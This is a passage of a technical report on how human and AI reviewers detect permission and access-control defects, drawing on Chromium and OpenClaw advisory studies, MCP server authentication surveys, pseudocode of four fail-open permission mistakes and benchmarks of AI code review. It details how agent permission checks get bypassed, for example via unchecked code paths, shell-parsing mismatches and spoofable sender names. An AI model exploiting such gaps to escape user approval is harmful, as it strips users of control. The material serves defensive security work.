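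Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies grouped defects. The C++ group includes use-after-free errors, which Chromium OS reviewers also missed nearly every time and which a reader can seldom confirm from the changed lines alone. The difference in buffer errors is harder to explain. Chromium OS reviewers caught 42 of 58, while the browser's reviewers caught six of 24. The two studies used different keywords and drew the missed defects from different places, so either could have overstated or understated how well its reviewers did. Rankings of defect types from a single project therefore need some caution, including the low position of access control in the Chromium OS data.

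### Access-control defects

The access-control figures from these studies are few.

| Source | Category | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Di Biase and colleagues | Too much privilege | 5 | 5 |
| Di Biase and colleagues | Privilege or sandbox issues | 2 | 0 |

In addition, one of the 11 security comments in di Biase and colleagues' random samples concerned the management of privileges.

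The Chromium OS figures are the most relevant because their access-control category includes faulty authorization. Reviewers caught eight of the 66 access-control cases, or 12%. This isn't a detection rate, because the researchers gathered the caught and missed cases separately, so the percentage depends on how thorough each search was. If the keyword search found only half of the cases that reviewers caught, the true number caught was 16. The 58 missed cases may also represent fewer separate bugs. The researchers traced each bug to about 1.6 changes on average, so 58 changes would be about 37 bugs. Under these two assumptions, reviewers caught 16 of 53, or 30%. Defects that nobody has discovered yet would lower that figure. The detection rate for access-control defects in Chromium OS was therefore probably well below half, but the data don't allow a more exact estimate.

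A comparison between types of defect is more robust. If the keyword search for caught defects missed the same share of every type, the error cancels out when one type's odds are divided by another's. The ratio of caught to missed defects was 8 to 58 for access control and 508 to 316 for all other defects together. The odds that reviewers had caught a defect were therefore roughly a twelfth as high for access control as for the rest (an odds ratio of about 0.09). The error would not cancel if reviewers discuss permission faults in ordinary language and memory faults in technical terms, since the keywords would then pick up more of the memory faults. But the keyword list included "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate", so this is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

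The browser figures suggest the opposite. Reviewers caught seven of the 12 privilege defects (58%), against 38% of all the security defects in that study, though with only 12 cases the difference could easily be chance. The categories also differ, because a program with more rights than it needs usually has a line of code that grants them, while a missing authorization check has no such line. If a reviewer's success depends on having a line to object to, both results could be right, and the Chromium OS figure would be the better guide to missing checks.

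*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) studied two large open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers' common concerns included authentication errors and privilege problems, but reviewers did not often mention the weaknesses behind the projects' known vulnerabilities. A reviewer can comment frequently on permissions and still miss the permission defects that matter, so the number of such comments is not good evidence of a thorough review.

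### Which reviews catch a defect

Paul and colleagues also studied what distinguished successful reviews. They recorded 18 attributes of each of the 890 reviews, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each attribute changes the odds of success. Given one successful and one unsuccessful review chosen at random, the model would rate the successful one higher about 91% of the time. Nine attributes made a significant difference.

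Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when

- the change was a bug fix, which multiplied the odds by about 4.6;
- the reviewer had carried out a larger share of the file's earlier reviews;
- the author and the reviewer had reviewed each other's code more often;
- the review took longer;
- the file's logic was more complex.

They were less likely to catch one when

- the change spread over more directories, which was the strongest predictor of all;
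- the file had already been through many changes;
- the file had attracted more comments in the current review;
- the reviewer had done more reviews in total.

A developer who adds a tool to an agent may well have to change the tool's own code, the list of available tools, the settings and the permission rules, which are often in different directories. Reviewers most need to ask whether the permission check still covers every path when they review this kind of change, but Chromium OS reviewers did worst on changes spread across directories. Paul and colleagues advise developers to avoid scattered changes where they can and reviewers to spend more time on those that remain.

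The bug-fix result is consistent with the experiment on instructions. Reviewers of a bug fix already know that something was wrong in that part of the code, and they may read it more suspiciously. However, the nine attributes are only correlated with whether reviewers caught a defect. The caught and missed defects also came from different records, so some of the differences between them may be due to how the researchers collected the data.

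Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews caught fewer defects. Paul and colleagues suggest that they may tire of reviewing or have less time for each change, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to recognize vulnerabilities. Edmundson and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from experience. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, however, people who often reviewed code did better. Both results could be right, because an experiment that asks each person for a single review can't capture the effects of a heavy workload. Frequent practice might help reviewers who have enough time but hurt those with a long queue.

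Researchers also disagree about whether more reviewers help. More than two reviewers took part in 39 of the 71 reviews that caught a security defect in the Chromium browser, and di Biase and colleagues recommend involving more people. But they do not report how many people took part in the reviews that missed defects, so these figures can't show whether the extra reviewers made a difference. Paul and colleagues compared reviews that caught defects with reviews that missed them and found no significant effect from the number of reviewers. Together with the Lucent results on team size, this makes it doubtful that a third or fourth approval adds much assurance. A reviewer's familiarity with the file seems to matter more.

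### Strangers to the code and a project's own experts

The Braz experiments may understate how well a team reviews its own code. Participants had never seen the code before, would never have to maintain it, and took part in return for a five-dollar donation to charity. The people who maintain a permission system know what it is supposed to do and suffer the consequences if it fails. Braz and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that their results might not hold for developers who review their own projects, because higher stakes make people more attentive.

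Some evidence supports this objection. Chromium OS reviewers did better on files they had reviewed before, and who read the code also mattered at Lucent. Security expertise seems to matter too. While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues showed the code to two security engineers, with five and two years of professional experience, and both found both vulnerabilities. Two people are a small sample, but fewer than half of the participants who had been asked to look for security problems found one of those vulnerabilities, the password in the log.

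However, the experiments were easier than real review in several respects. The changes were short and self-contained, and participants could see everything they needed to recognize the defect. None of them had to know that a function in another file should have called a check. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 165 completed it, and the researchers excluded another 15. Those who finished were probably more interested in code review than the average developer. A project's own experts would start with an advantage but face a harder task.

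The field studies address the objection more directly, because the people who missed those defects were the project's own reviewers. Chromium OS requires several people to approve each change, and the browser's rules ask for reviewers who know the relevant part of the code, including an owner responsible for its quality. Vulnerabilities still got past these reviewers. In Chromium OS, they missed 58 cases of improper access control and caught eight. The objection may be right about the overall level of the experimental figures, but the evidence that reviewers are poor at detecting access-control defects comes from people reviewing their own project's code.

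Projects also don't always use the expertise they have. A security expert invited by a reviewer found the defect in only three of the browser's 71 successful reviews. If experts are as good as the two engineers suggest, inviting one to review every change to the permission code should help more than adding another general reviewer. None of these studies tested that directly.

Much agent software has fewer people who know the code well than Chromium does. In a year-old project, a reviewer may have seen the file only a few times. Paul and colleagues found a benefit when reviewers know the file and when pairs know each other's habits, but that familiarity takes time to build. Until then, studies of reviewers unfamiliar with the code may describe the team's reviews fairly well.

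## Mistakes in agents' permission code and why readers miss them

Paul and colleagues' explanation of why Chromium OS reviewers missed access-control defects probably applies to agents too. Whether a change to permission code is safe often depends on something outside the changed lines, such as what another function does or what a prompt told the user. This makes four kinds of mistake hard to see, all of which can be defined using a short invented function. Much of the published evidence on such defects in agents comes from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer and can use the shell, files, a browser and messaging accounts.

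### A correct check to start from

Suppose that an agent has a tool for writing text to a file. Its specification allows a write only if the user has approved writing to that same file, either for this call or earlier in the same session. This code follows the specification:

```
 1  write_file(path, text):
 2      target = resolve(path)
 3      if not may_write(target):
 4          return "refused"
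 5      disk_write(target, text)
 6
 7  may_write(target):
 8      try:
 9          if approvals.has(target, session):
10              return true
11          answer = ask_user("Write to " + target + "?")
12          if answer is "yes, for this session":
13              approvals.add(target, session)
14          return (answer is "yes" or "yes, for this session")
15      on error:
16          return false
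```

`resolve` finds the file that a path leads to, since a path can be a link to a file somewhere else. `may_write` looks for an earlier approval and, if there is none, asks the user. If anything goes wrong, it returns `false` and the tool refuses the call, so the check fails closed. `disk_write` writes the file and contains no check.

Even this version relies on the unstated assumption that nothing redirects the target between line 2 and line 5. The specification also has a weakness, because an approval covers any edit to the file, whatever text it adds or removes. A user who allows one harmless edit "for this session" therefore also allows later edits that they may never see.

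In a real project, these 16 lines would probably sit in several files. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which tests AI review on the permission code of four agent frameworks, lists permission judges and approval callbacks as separate modules. Each of the four mistakes below changes only a few lines.

### A second path without the check

A developer adds a tool that restores a file from a backup:

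```
restore_backup(path):
    disk_write(resolve(path), read_backup(path))
```

The reviewer sees two new lines that do what the name describes, but the tool also overwrites a file without anyone's approval. To notice this, the reviewer has to know that `disk_write` contains no check and that every function calling it must call `may_write` first. The same two lines would be correct in a project where `disk_write` did its own checking, so the reviewer can't tell from the change alone whether they are correct here.

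Reviewers also cannot object every time they see no check. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code behind 446 of OpenClaw's security advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities). In the authorization defects, a check usually existed somewhere in the software, often in a helper function some distance from the action. If correct code has the same layout, a function with no visible check looks normal.

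Sometimes the check is missing entirely. OpenClaw can confine an agent's tools to a container. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, found that OpenClaw passed its container settings to the container software without checking them, so a bad setting could undo the confinement. The developers had assumed that only a trusted operator would supply those settings. The fix added 691 lines and removed six. The original code had no faulty line for a reviewer to point to, so the reviewer would have had to ask who else could influence the settings.

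### A check on something other than what runs

Users complain that the prompt shows a long, unfamiliar file location, so a developer gives the check the original path instead:

```
write_file(path, text):
    if not may_write(path):
        return "refused"
    disk_write(resolve(path), text)
```

Moving the `resolve(path)` call after the permission check keeps all the same functions and makes the prompt easier to read. But if `path` is a link, the user approves one file and the tool writes to another. To catch this, the reviewer has to know what `resolve` does and why an earlier developer called it before the check.

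Shell commands make this kind of mistake much harder to spot. OpenClaw's command policy decided whether a command was on the allowlist by analysing its text. The shell then interpreted the same text by its own complicated rules, so the command that ran could differ from the one the policy had approved. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the concentration of defects in the command policy to the assumption that the two interpretations would match. A reviewer of that code needs to know the shell's rules, which are not in the project, at least as well as the policy's author did.

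Code that checks people can contain the same mistake. OpenClaw lets its operator list the people whose messages the agent may act on. Thirteen advisories describe code that compared this list with a name the sender could change, although the messaging platform also supplied a permanent identifier. For one platform, the project had a test confirming that matching by user name worked, and the fix reversed the test's expected result. Seeing that test pass would reasonably have reassured a reviewer, since the fact that makes the code unsafe, that senders can change their user names, is in the messaging platform's documentation.

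*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories for since-fixed approval flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what ran, and in five, it still applied after the facts behind it had changed.

### An error that turns into permission

The log of the invented tool shows refusals that no user made, because `may_write` returns `false` whenever it meets an error. A developer corrects this:

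```
    on error:
        return "unknown"
```

The reviewer sees a more accurate answer replacing a misleading one. Whether the change is safe depends on line 3, which refuses the call if `not may_write(target)`. Python and JavaScript treat any non-empty string as true, so the check now fails open and the tool writes the file when the answer is "unknown". To catch this, the reviewer would have to find every function that calls `may_write` and see how each one handles an answer that is neither true nor false.

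This mistake can stay hidden for a long time because it has no effect until something else breaks. It has an official heading in the Common Weakness Enumeration: MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* covers the "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". (MITRE is the organisation that maintains the catalogue.)

Code can also allow an action by default when no error occurs. One OpenClaw check had a list of permitted command options and a list of forbidden ones, and it let through any option that was on neither. The fixed version refuses unrecognized options. A reader could have confirmed that every entry on both lists was right and still missed the defect. Sixteen of the advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied concern incomplete lists of forbidden items. The researchers observe that a reader can't tell such code from correct code without an outside specification of what the list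 should contain.

A setting may have no effect for a similar reason. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 confirmed faults from 473 projects that supply tools to AI models. It gives settings that the software accepts but does not enforce as a leading example of the reliability problems in these projects. Most of the faults do not involve permissions. But if an ignored setting is a restriction, the user will believe that a limit is in place, and so will a reviewer who reads only the code that accepts the setting.

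### An approval that grows after the user gives it

An agent that edits ten files in one folder asks the user ten questions. To reduce the prompts, a developer changes line 13:

```
            approvals.add(folder_of(target), session)
```

Suppose `approvals.has` already accepts a folder containing the file. The reviewer sees one altered argument and a sensible reason for it. But the prompt still names a single file, so a user who approves that file unknowingly approves the whole folder. In a real project, the prompt's wording would probably be in the interface code, which this change does not touch.

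How long an approval lasts also depends on when the session ends. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork keeps file permissions when a user reopens an old session, so approval "for this session" can last much longer than one sitting. If a tool that deletes files checks the same permission list, approval to write files also allows deleting them.

Designers have good reasons to store users' answers to permission prompts, since people who see too many prompts tend to approve too much. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only three ask the user to make decisions as they come up, and two of these apply each answer to later requests. Commercial agents generally let users change their permissions afterwards, which most of the proposals don't address.

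*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature survey, lists "authorization is checked once and trusted forever" among four root causes of recurring defects. The survey presents the list as an interpretation of the literature and does not count cases. Besides approvals, this root cause covers files that the software validated once and tool descriptions that it accepted once, when either can change later.

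### OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw accumulated 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by the part of the software that contained the defect and compared the result with a snapshot from February.

| Part of OpenClaw | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Message channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
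| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Other parts | 5 (2.6%) | 17 (3.6%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway authenticates connections and passes requests between the other parts. The message channels connect OpenClaw to platforms such as Slack and Telegram, and control whose messages reach the agent. Tool dispatch lies between the model's decision to use a tool and the tool itself. These three parts and the command policy account for 82% of the advisories. The table groups defects by location rather than kind, so it includes some unrelated to permissions, such as passwords or tokens written to a log.

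Suwansathit and colleagues trace the overall pattern to how OpenClaw made its checks. Each part did its own checking, often separately at each place where the code performed an action, and no common boundary enforced one rule for all of them. This is clearest in the message channels, where each of the 15 platforms had its own adapter and the adapters shared no code for identifying senders or verifying incoming messages. Their developers worked separately, from different platforms' documentation, and kept making the same mistakes. Of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, 13 concerned the changeable names, 10 concerned missing or inconsistent verification of incoming messages, and 12 concerned leaked credentials or unsafe content reaching the agent.

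Scattered checks also make it hard to see how defects combine. In one case, three defects, each of moderate or high severity, together gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Each part of the code relied on an assumption about the others that was reasonable in isolation, so someone reviewing one part would have had little reason to object. No piece of code handled the whole path from the model's request to the command that ran.

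Zhang and colleagues collected a later and larger set, 602 advisories up to May 15, and recovered the faulty source code for 446 of them. They used the catalogue classes that OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had assigned. The right-hand column below approximately matches those classes with the four mistakes.

| Class of weakness | Advisories (of 446) | Closest mistake |
|---|---|---|
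| Incorrect authorization | 77 | Any of the four |
| Path leading outside the permitted folder | 31 | Check on something other than what runs |
| Missing authorization, under two catalogue entries | 18 and 10 | Second path without the check |
| Incomplete list of forbidden items | 16 | Allowing by default |
| Link leading to another file | 15 | Check on something other than what runs |
| Change between the check and the action | 10 | Check on something other than what runs |
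| Missing authentication | 10 | Second path without the check |

Zhang and colleagues list no class specifically for approvals that are too broad or last too long. Such cases are either rare or counted under broader classes, most likely incorrect authorization.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of how AI agents help to fix vulnerabilities, includes a reference set of 13,199 advisories on GitHub projects of all kinds. Incorrect authorization accounts for 6.0% of that set, compared with 17% of the OpenClaw advisories. Missing authorization accounts for 5.4%, compared with 2% to 6% for OpenClaw, depending on whether one or both catalogue entries are counted. So OpenClaw has stood out for permission checks that exist but give the wrong result. However, OpenClaw is only one product, and whoever files an advisory has some freedom in choosing its class.

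Reports from users and developers show a similar pattern. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and 180 issues from its GitHub project, and assigned them 521 weakness labels in 59 classes. The labels were concentrated in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They record what people reported, and the study did not confirm that each report was a real vulnerability. The study started with 358 GitHub issues that already had a security label, and only half of those described a concrete concern.

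### Servers that accept any caller

Even a correct permission check in an agent does not protect a tool from other programs that can use it directly. This problem can arise with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and it can run on the user's own computer or remotely on a network. If a remote server does not authenticate its callers, anyone who can reach it can use its tools without going through the agent's checks.

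Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines and sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of these, 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers examined a random 100 of those and found that only one was not a real MCP server.

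| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth (the user logs in and grants access to an account) | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% overstates the danger, because when Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at a random selection of the servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold anything sensitive. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that exposed more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers. Zhou and colleagues do not estimate how many others are like it.

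A code reviewer might have found nothing wrong with some of these servers. The first version of the standard did not require authentication for remote servers. A March 2025 revision added that requirement, so unchanged code that had followed the standard in 2024 became deficient. Whether a server is remote may also depend on how someone installs it, which the code under review may not show.

Authentication alone is also not enough, because a server may authorize one caller and then let others use the result. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6,137 MCP servers with a purpose-built tool. Some servers never check authorization, many check once and reuse the stored result for whoever calls next, and a smaller number tie authorization to the particular caller. The tool classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure because authorization was missing,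 stored or reused.

That figure describes how the code handles authorization, not how many servers an outsider could exploit. Failing to distinguish between callers does little harm on a server that only ever has one. In a preliminary analysis of 87 widely used MCP projects, the researchers also found eight (9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The two percentages come from different samples and different standards of seriousness, and the 9% figure is probably closer to what most people would call a vulnerability.

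### Why the counts say little about review

An advisory describes a defect that reached users. The records that Zhang and colleagues downloaded contain a description, a severity, a class, dates and affected versions, but not whether anybody had reviewed the faulty code. The researchers had to look up the fixes in a second database and could not recover 130 of them. Finding out what review missed would require tracing each defect back to its review, as Paul and colleagues did for Chromium OS, but none of these studies of OpenClaw did that.

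Nobody knows how many defects reviewers caught before release, either, so the advisories alone can't establish a detection rate. They cover only the defects that surfaced later. With 470 advisories, the detection rate would be at most 10% if reviewers had caught 52 defects, and at most 95% if they had caught 8,930.

Advisory counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. OpenClaw gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues note that this made it an unusually visible target before it had a mature process for handling security reports. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February. About a third of the 446 advisories with source code were high or critical, compared with half of the GitHub reference set, as one would expect if intense searching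 also turned up smaller problems. An obscure agent may have no advisories because no one has searched it.

The distribution across parts is no more stable than the total. Command policy fell from the largest category in February to the third largest in April, even though its count rose by 31, probably because researchers were finding new places to look. One mistake can also produce many advisories. The same confusion over names led to 13 advisories in different adapters, whereas a project with a single shared adapter might have published one.

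### One central check that refuses by default

Scattered checks create a particular difficulty for reviewers, because forgetting one leaves no trace in the change. A different design makes the omission visible:

```
rules = { read_file: "allow", write_file: "ask" }

run_tool(call):
    if decide(call, rules) is not "allow":
        return "refused"
    start(call)
```

Every tool call goes through `run_tool`. The function `decide` looks up the tool in `rules`. It returns "allow" if the entry is "allow", or if the entry is "ask" and the user says yes. If the tool has no entry, it returns "refuse".

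Now suppose that the developer adds `restore_backup` and forgets about permissions. The tool refuses every call, and the developer finds out the first time they try it. To make it work, they have to add an entry to `rules`, perhaps `restore_backup: "allow"`. The reviewer sees that line in the change and, without knowing where any other check is, can ask why restoring a file needs no approval when writing one does. Under the earlier design, the same omission would have allowed the calls. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default, applied to code review.

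In this design, `run_tool` starts a tool only if the decision is exactly "allow", so it also refuses when the decision is "unknown" or any other unexpected value. A reviewer can check that one comparison instead of every caller.

A rule for each tool still leaves a gap, because a tool can do more than its name suggests. For example, a code formatter with an "allow" entry might rewrite files. Putting a check inside `disk_write` closes this gap for any tool that writes files through that function. Android works in a similar way. Huang and colleagues explain that the operating system itself enforces permissions when an app accesses the camera, the microphone or the user's location, so enforcement does not depend on how developers wrote their apps.

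Huang and colleagues doubt that one permission interface could cover everything MCP tools do, because the tools range from database queries to screen control. This objection applies more to using one set of permissions for all tools than to checking permissions in one place. `run_tool` only has to find the rule for a tool, apply it, and refuse if there isn't one. The details can differ from rule to rule.

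Reviewers would still have to look beyond the change to confirm that no code reaches a tool or the disk by another route. This is a single fact about the whole project, and a simple search program can help confirm it. A project can also run its tools in a process that can reach the disk only through the checked function. The operating system then blocks any other disk access, even if a reviewer misses the call that attempts it.

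Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a shared function for identifying senders, "implemented once and audited once", would have prevented all 13 advisories about changeable names. That is plausible but not certain, because the author of the shared function might have made the same mistake. Suppose 15 developers each write one adapter, and each has an independent 90% chance of choosing the right identifier. The chance that all 15 adapters are correct is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, compared with 90% if one of those developers writes a function that all the adapters share. The average number of faulty adapters is 1.5 in both cases, because a mistake in the shared function breaks all 15. A shared function helps mostly because it takes less work to review and fix. A team that would never find time for 15 careful reviews may manage one, and one fix repairs every adapter.

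Keeping permission rules in one file can also make mistakes harder to catch in review. Every new tool requires another entry in that file, and Chromium OS reviewers were less likely to catch a defect in a file that had already been through many changes. But they did better on files they had reviewed before, and a file that changes often gives the same few reviewers regular practice. It is uncertain which effect would be stronger for a list of permission rules. A team can at least require one of those reviewers to approve any change to the file.

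Centralizing permission checks does little to help when the check examines the wrong thing. OpenClaw's command policy was already a shared component, but it still accumulated 77 advisories because it examined the text of a command, while the shell decided what that text meant. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest reducing the room for interpretation, for example by running an approved program directly with its arguments, without a shell. Stored approvals also remain hard to review. A single list of approvals is easier to read than several, but the wording the user saw is still in the interface code, so a reviewer has to open both to check whether the stored rule matches it.

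## AI models as reviewers of permission code

A human reviewer may not have time to open every file that writes to the disk, but a language model can do so for each change. Many teams therefore use a model as a reviewer, especially where agents write code faster than people can read it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models find many authorization defects when pointed at the right code but miss most of them when left to explore a large project, and that their verdicts on whole changes are unreliable.

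### What the model receives and returns

A reviewing model receives instructions, the code and usually a description of what the change should do. In the simplest arrangement it sees only the altered lines and answers once, while in fuller ones it works as an agent. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, ran Claude Code in a sealed container that held the whole project with the change applied, along with the bug report the change was meant to resolve. The model could open files, run commands, and write and run its own tests, but it could not see the official fix or the tests used to decide whether its verdict was right. It returned a verdict of pass or fail, a list of findings, and remarks that did not affect the verdict. Fifteen of the 810 reviews came back in an unreadable format. A team that uses such a reviewer as a gate has to decide how to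 handle unreadable verdicts, and treating them as rejections makes the gate fail closed.

More context does not always help AI reviewers. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight leading models given only the changed lines found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and all eight did worse when the prompt also included the surrounding files. Models reviewing permission code still need the rest of the project to notice a missing check, but they may do better by looking up what they need than by receiving everything at once.

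An AI reviewer's findings need to be confirmed. The strongest confirmation is a demonstration, such as an input with the wrong output it produced, and 216 of the 232 rejections in Shen and colleagues' experiment included one. Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) evaluates CrossAudit, a system that runs ordinary code checks before a model from a different company reads the work. The model grades each finding as blocking or advisory, and a blocked change goes back to the authoring model for up to three revisions by default. In most teams a developer makes the final decision. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most comments from AI agents, though developers can also reject correct comments.

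### A test on agents' own permission code

Kwon Sungjin's *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* tested AI review on five files from four agent frameworks, each 162 to 219 lines long. Three are permission code: OpenCode's command allowlist (`arity.ts`), the part of Hermes Agent that sends dangerous commands to a person for approval (`permissions.py`), and the part of Goose that uses a model to identify which tool calls only read data (`permission_judge.rs`). The other two are OpenHuman's code for scoring how stale a memory is and a page of written instructions from Hermes Agent.

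A quality-assurance engineer who was new to the five files read them before any model did and recorded eight defects. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each file in two ways. In one, it followed a long procedure that had it cover design, security, interfaces and maintainability in turn and then challenge its own findings. In the other, it received a plain prompt that asked for all design and security defects.

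| File | Defect the engineer recorded | Long procedure | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `arity.ts` | 138 hard-coded entries without structure or tests | Partly found | Partly found |
| `permissions.py` | Broad error handling that hides failures | Found | Partly found |
| `permission_judge.rs` | Deeply nested conditions | Partly found | Partly found |
| Memory scoring | Safeguards that can never run | Found | Missed |
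| Memory scoring | Three separate safeguards for one limit | Partly found | Partly found |
| Instructions | Text that stops mid-section | Missed | Missed |
| Instructions | Inconsistent formatting | Missed | Missed |
| Instructions | Placeholders that stop the examples from running | Missed | Missed |

The long procedure fully found two of the eight defects and the plain prompt none. From their descriptions, none of the eight appears to let an unauthorized call run. The broad error handling probably returns "deny" for any error, as in Kwon's own example of this kind of defect, so it would block the call and only hide the reason. The experiment therefore measured how often a model agreed with one careful reader about code quality, not how often it would find a missing permission check.

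The result did not replicate. Both reviews had taken place in one session, with the long procedure first, so its findings could have influenced the second review. The scorer also knew which prompt had produced each review. Kwon later repeated the comparison in separate sessions, running each prompt three times per file, and had a model from another family score the results without knowing which prompt had produced them. Counting each of the eight defects once per run, the model fully found 6 of 24 with the long procedure and 5 of 24 with the plain prompt. It never found the three defects in the instructions with either prompt, so its results on the other five were 6 of 15 and 5 of 15.

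Regrading did not support the original severity grades either. The two original reviews had given seven findings the top grade. When Kwon removed the grades and labels and had models from three families grade all the findings again, no model gave any finding the top grade. The models judged between 10% and 20% of the findings to be factually wrong. One of the seven concerned the Goose file, where a response the code can't read leaves an empty list of read-only tools. An empty list approves nothing automatically, so the code fails closed and the finding was a false alarm. A developer who receives a severe finding about permission code should first check whether the error leads to refusal or to permission.

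Kwon also ran Semgrep, a static analyzer, on the four code files, and it reported nothing. With all its rules switched on, Ruff, a Python checker, flagged the broad error handling but not the consequence, which is that the calling code can't tell an error from a refusal. These were general-purpose rules, and a project could write its own.

Kwon fixed the design and decision rule of a larger test in advance. The test added eight files with publicly disclosed security defects, for a total of 16 known defects, and seven repaired files as controls. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and Claude Opus 5.5, a larger one, reviewed the files in 184 runs, using either the long procedure or a one-sentence instruction. The table gives differences in the share of defects found, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

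| Scoring | Long procedure minus one sentence | Opus 5.5 minus Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully found only (strict) | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) |
| Fully or partly found (lenient) | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) |

Under strict scoring, the stronger model mattered more than the procedure. Under lenient scoring, the main measure, the long procedure did worse than a one-sentence instruction. The decision rule did not cover that outcome, so it gave no verdict. The procedure was about 54 kilobytes long, and its length rather than its structure may have done the harm. The sample is also small, with only 16 defects, four of which the models almost never found. Still, the result matches what Braz and colleagues found with human reviewers. Asking them to look for security problems helped a great deal, and adding a checklist helped hardly at all.

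### Finding authorization defects

Web applications provide better evidence on authorization, because each of their routes (an address that accepts requests, with the code that answers them) must check whether the caller may act on the requested object, much as an agent must check each tool call. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) collected 30 access-control vulnerabilities, all published in 2025 or later, from 25 applications. They asked MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model, to audit each application's entire source code, and it found three of the 30. The model could take up to 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the audit finished. The median application had 220 routes, so the model probably left most of them unread.

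The researchers then had agents list every route and gave each route to a separate run of the same model, which raised the number found to 18. When they next asked the model to state what each route must guarantee and describe a request that would break the guarantee, it found 19, and the average number of reports per application fell from 119 to 77. Semgrep and CodeQL, another static analyzer, found none of the 30.

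The full method missed 11 defects. Three were on routes that were not on the list, and the model read the code of the other eight but did not report them. False alarms were also common. A security researcher confirmed 42% of a sample of reports without seeing another model's verdicts on them. Results also varied between runs: on the eight smallest test cases, a single run found 68% of the defects on average, and only 50% were found in all five runs. A single run that reports no defects is therefore weak evidence that even a small application has none.

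Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, instead told the reviewer which route to examine. They used 69 routes with known access-control defects, each before and after its fix, and measured how often each reviewer raised an alarm. The four model-based reviewers in the table all used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in November 2026. Each figure is an average over 35 code repositories.

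| Reviewer | Alarm on the vulnerable version | Alarm on the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with the whole repository | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| OpenAI's Codex, with the whole repository | 97.1% | 22.9% |
| The model alone, given an extract of the route's code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT, the researchers' own system | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| CodeQL (excluding code in the Go language) | 0% | 0% |

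Semgrep raised alarms almost as often after the fix as before it, so its alarms did little to distinguish fixed code from unfixed code. The same model found about twice as many defects when it could explore the repository as when it saw only an extract, as we would expect if the facts needed to judge the code are often in other files.

The gap between three out of 30 and more than 90% comes partly from differences in the models and applications. But Duarte and colleagues' increase from three to 18 with one model suggests that directing the model to the right route accounts for much of it. A team using a model to review permission code should therefore list every path by which a tool can run and request a separate review of each, instead of asking whether the project has any permission problems.

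A model may also correctly flag a function as defective but misidentify the defect. In a second set of 41 functions with defects that Yang and colleagues had discovered, Claude Code raised an alarm on 34 and Codex on 40, but they located the unauthorized access in only 21 and 23 cases. A developer who relied on the other alarms might have repaired the wrong code.

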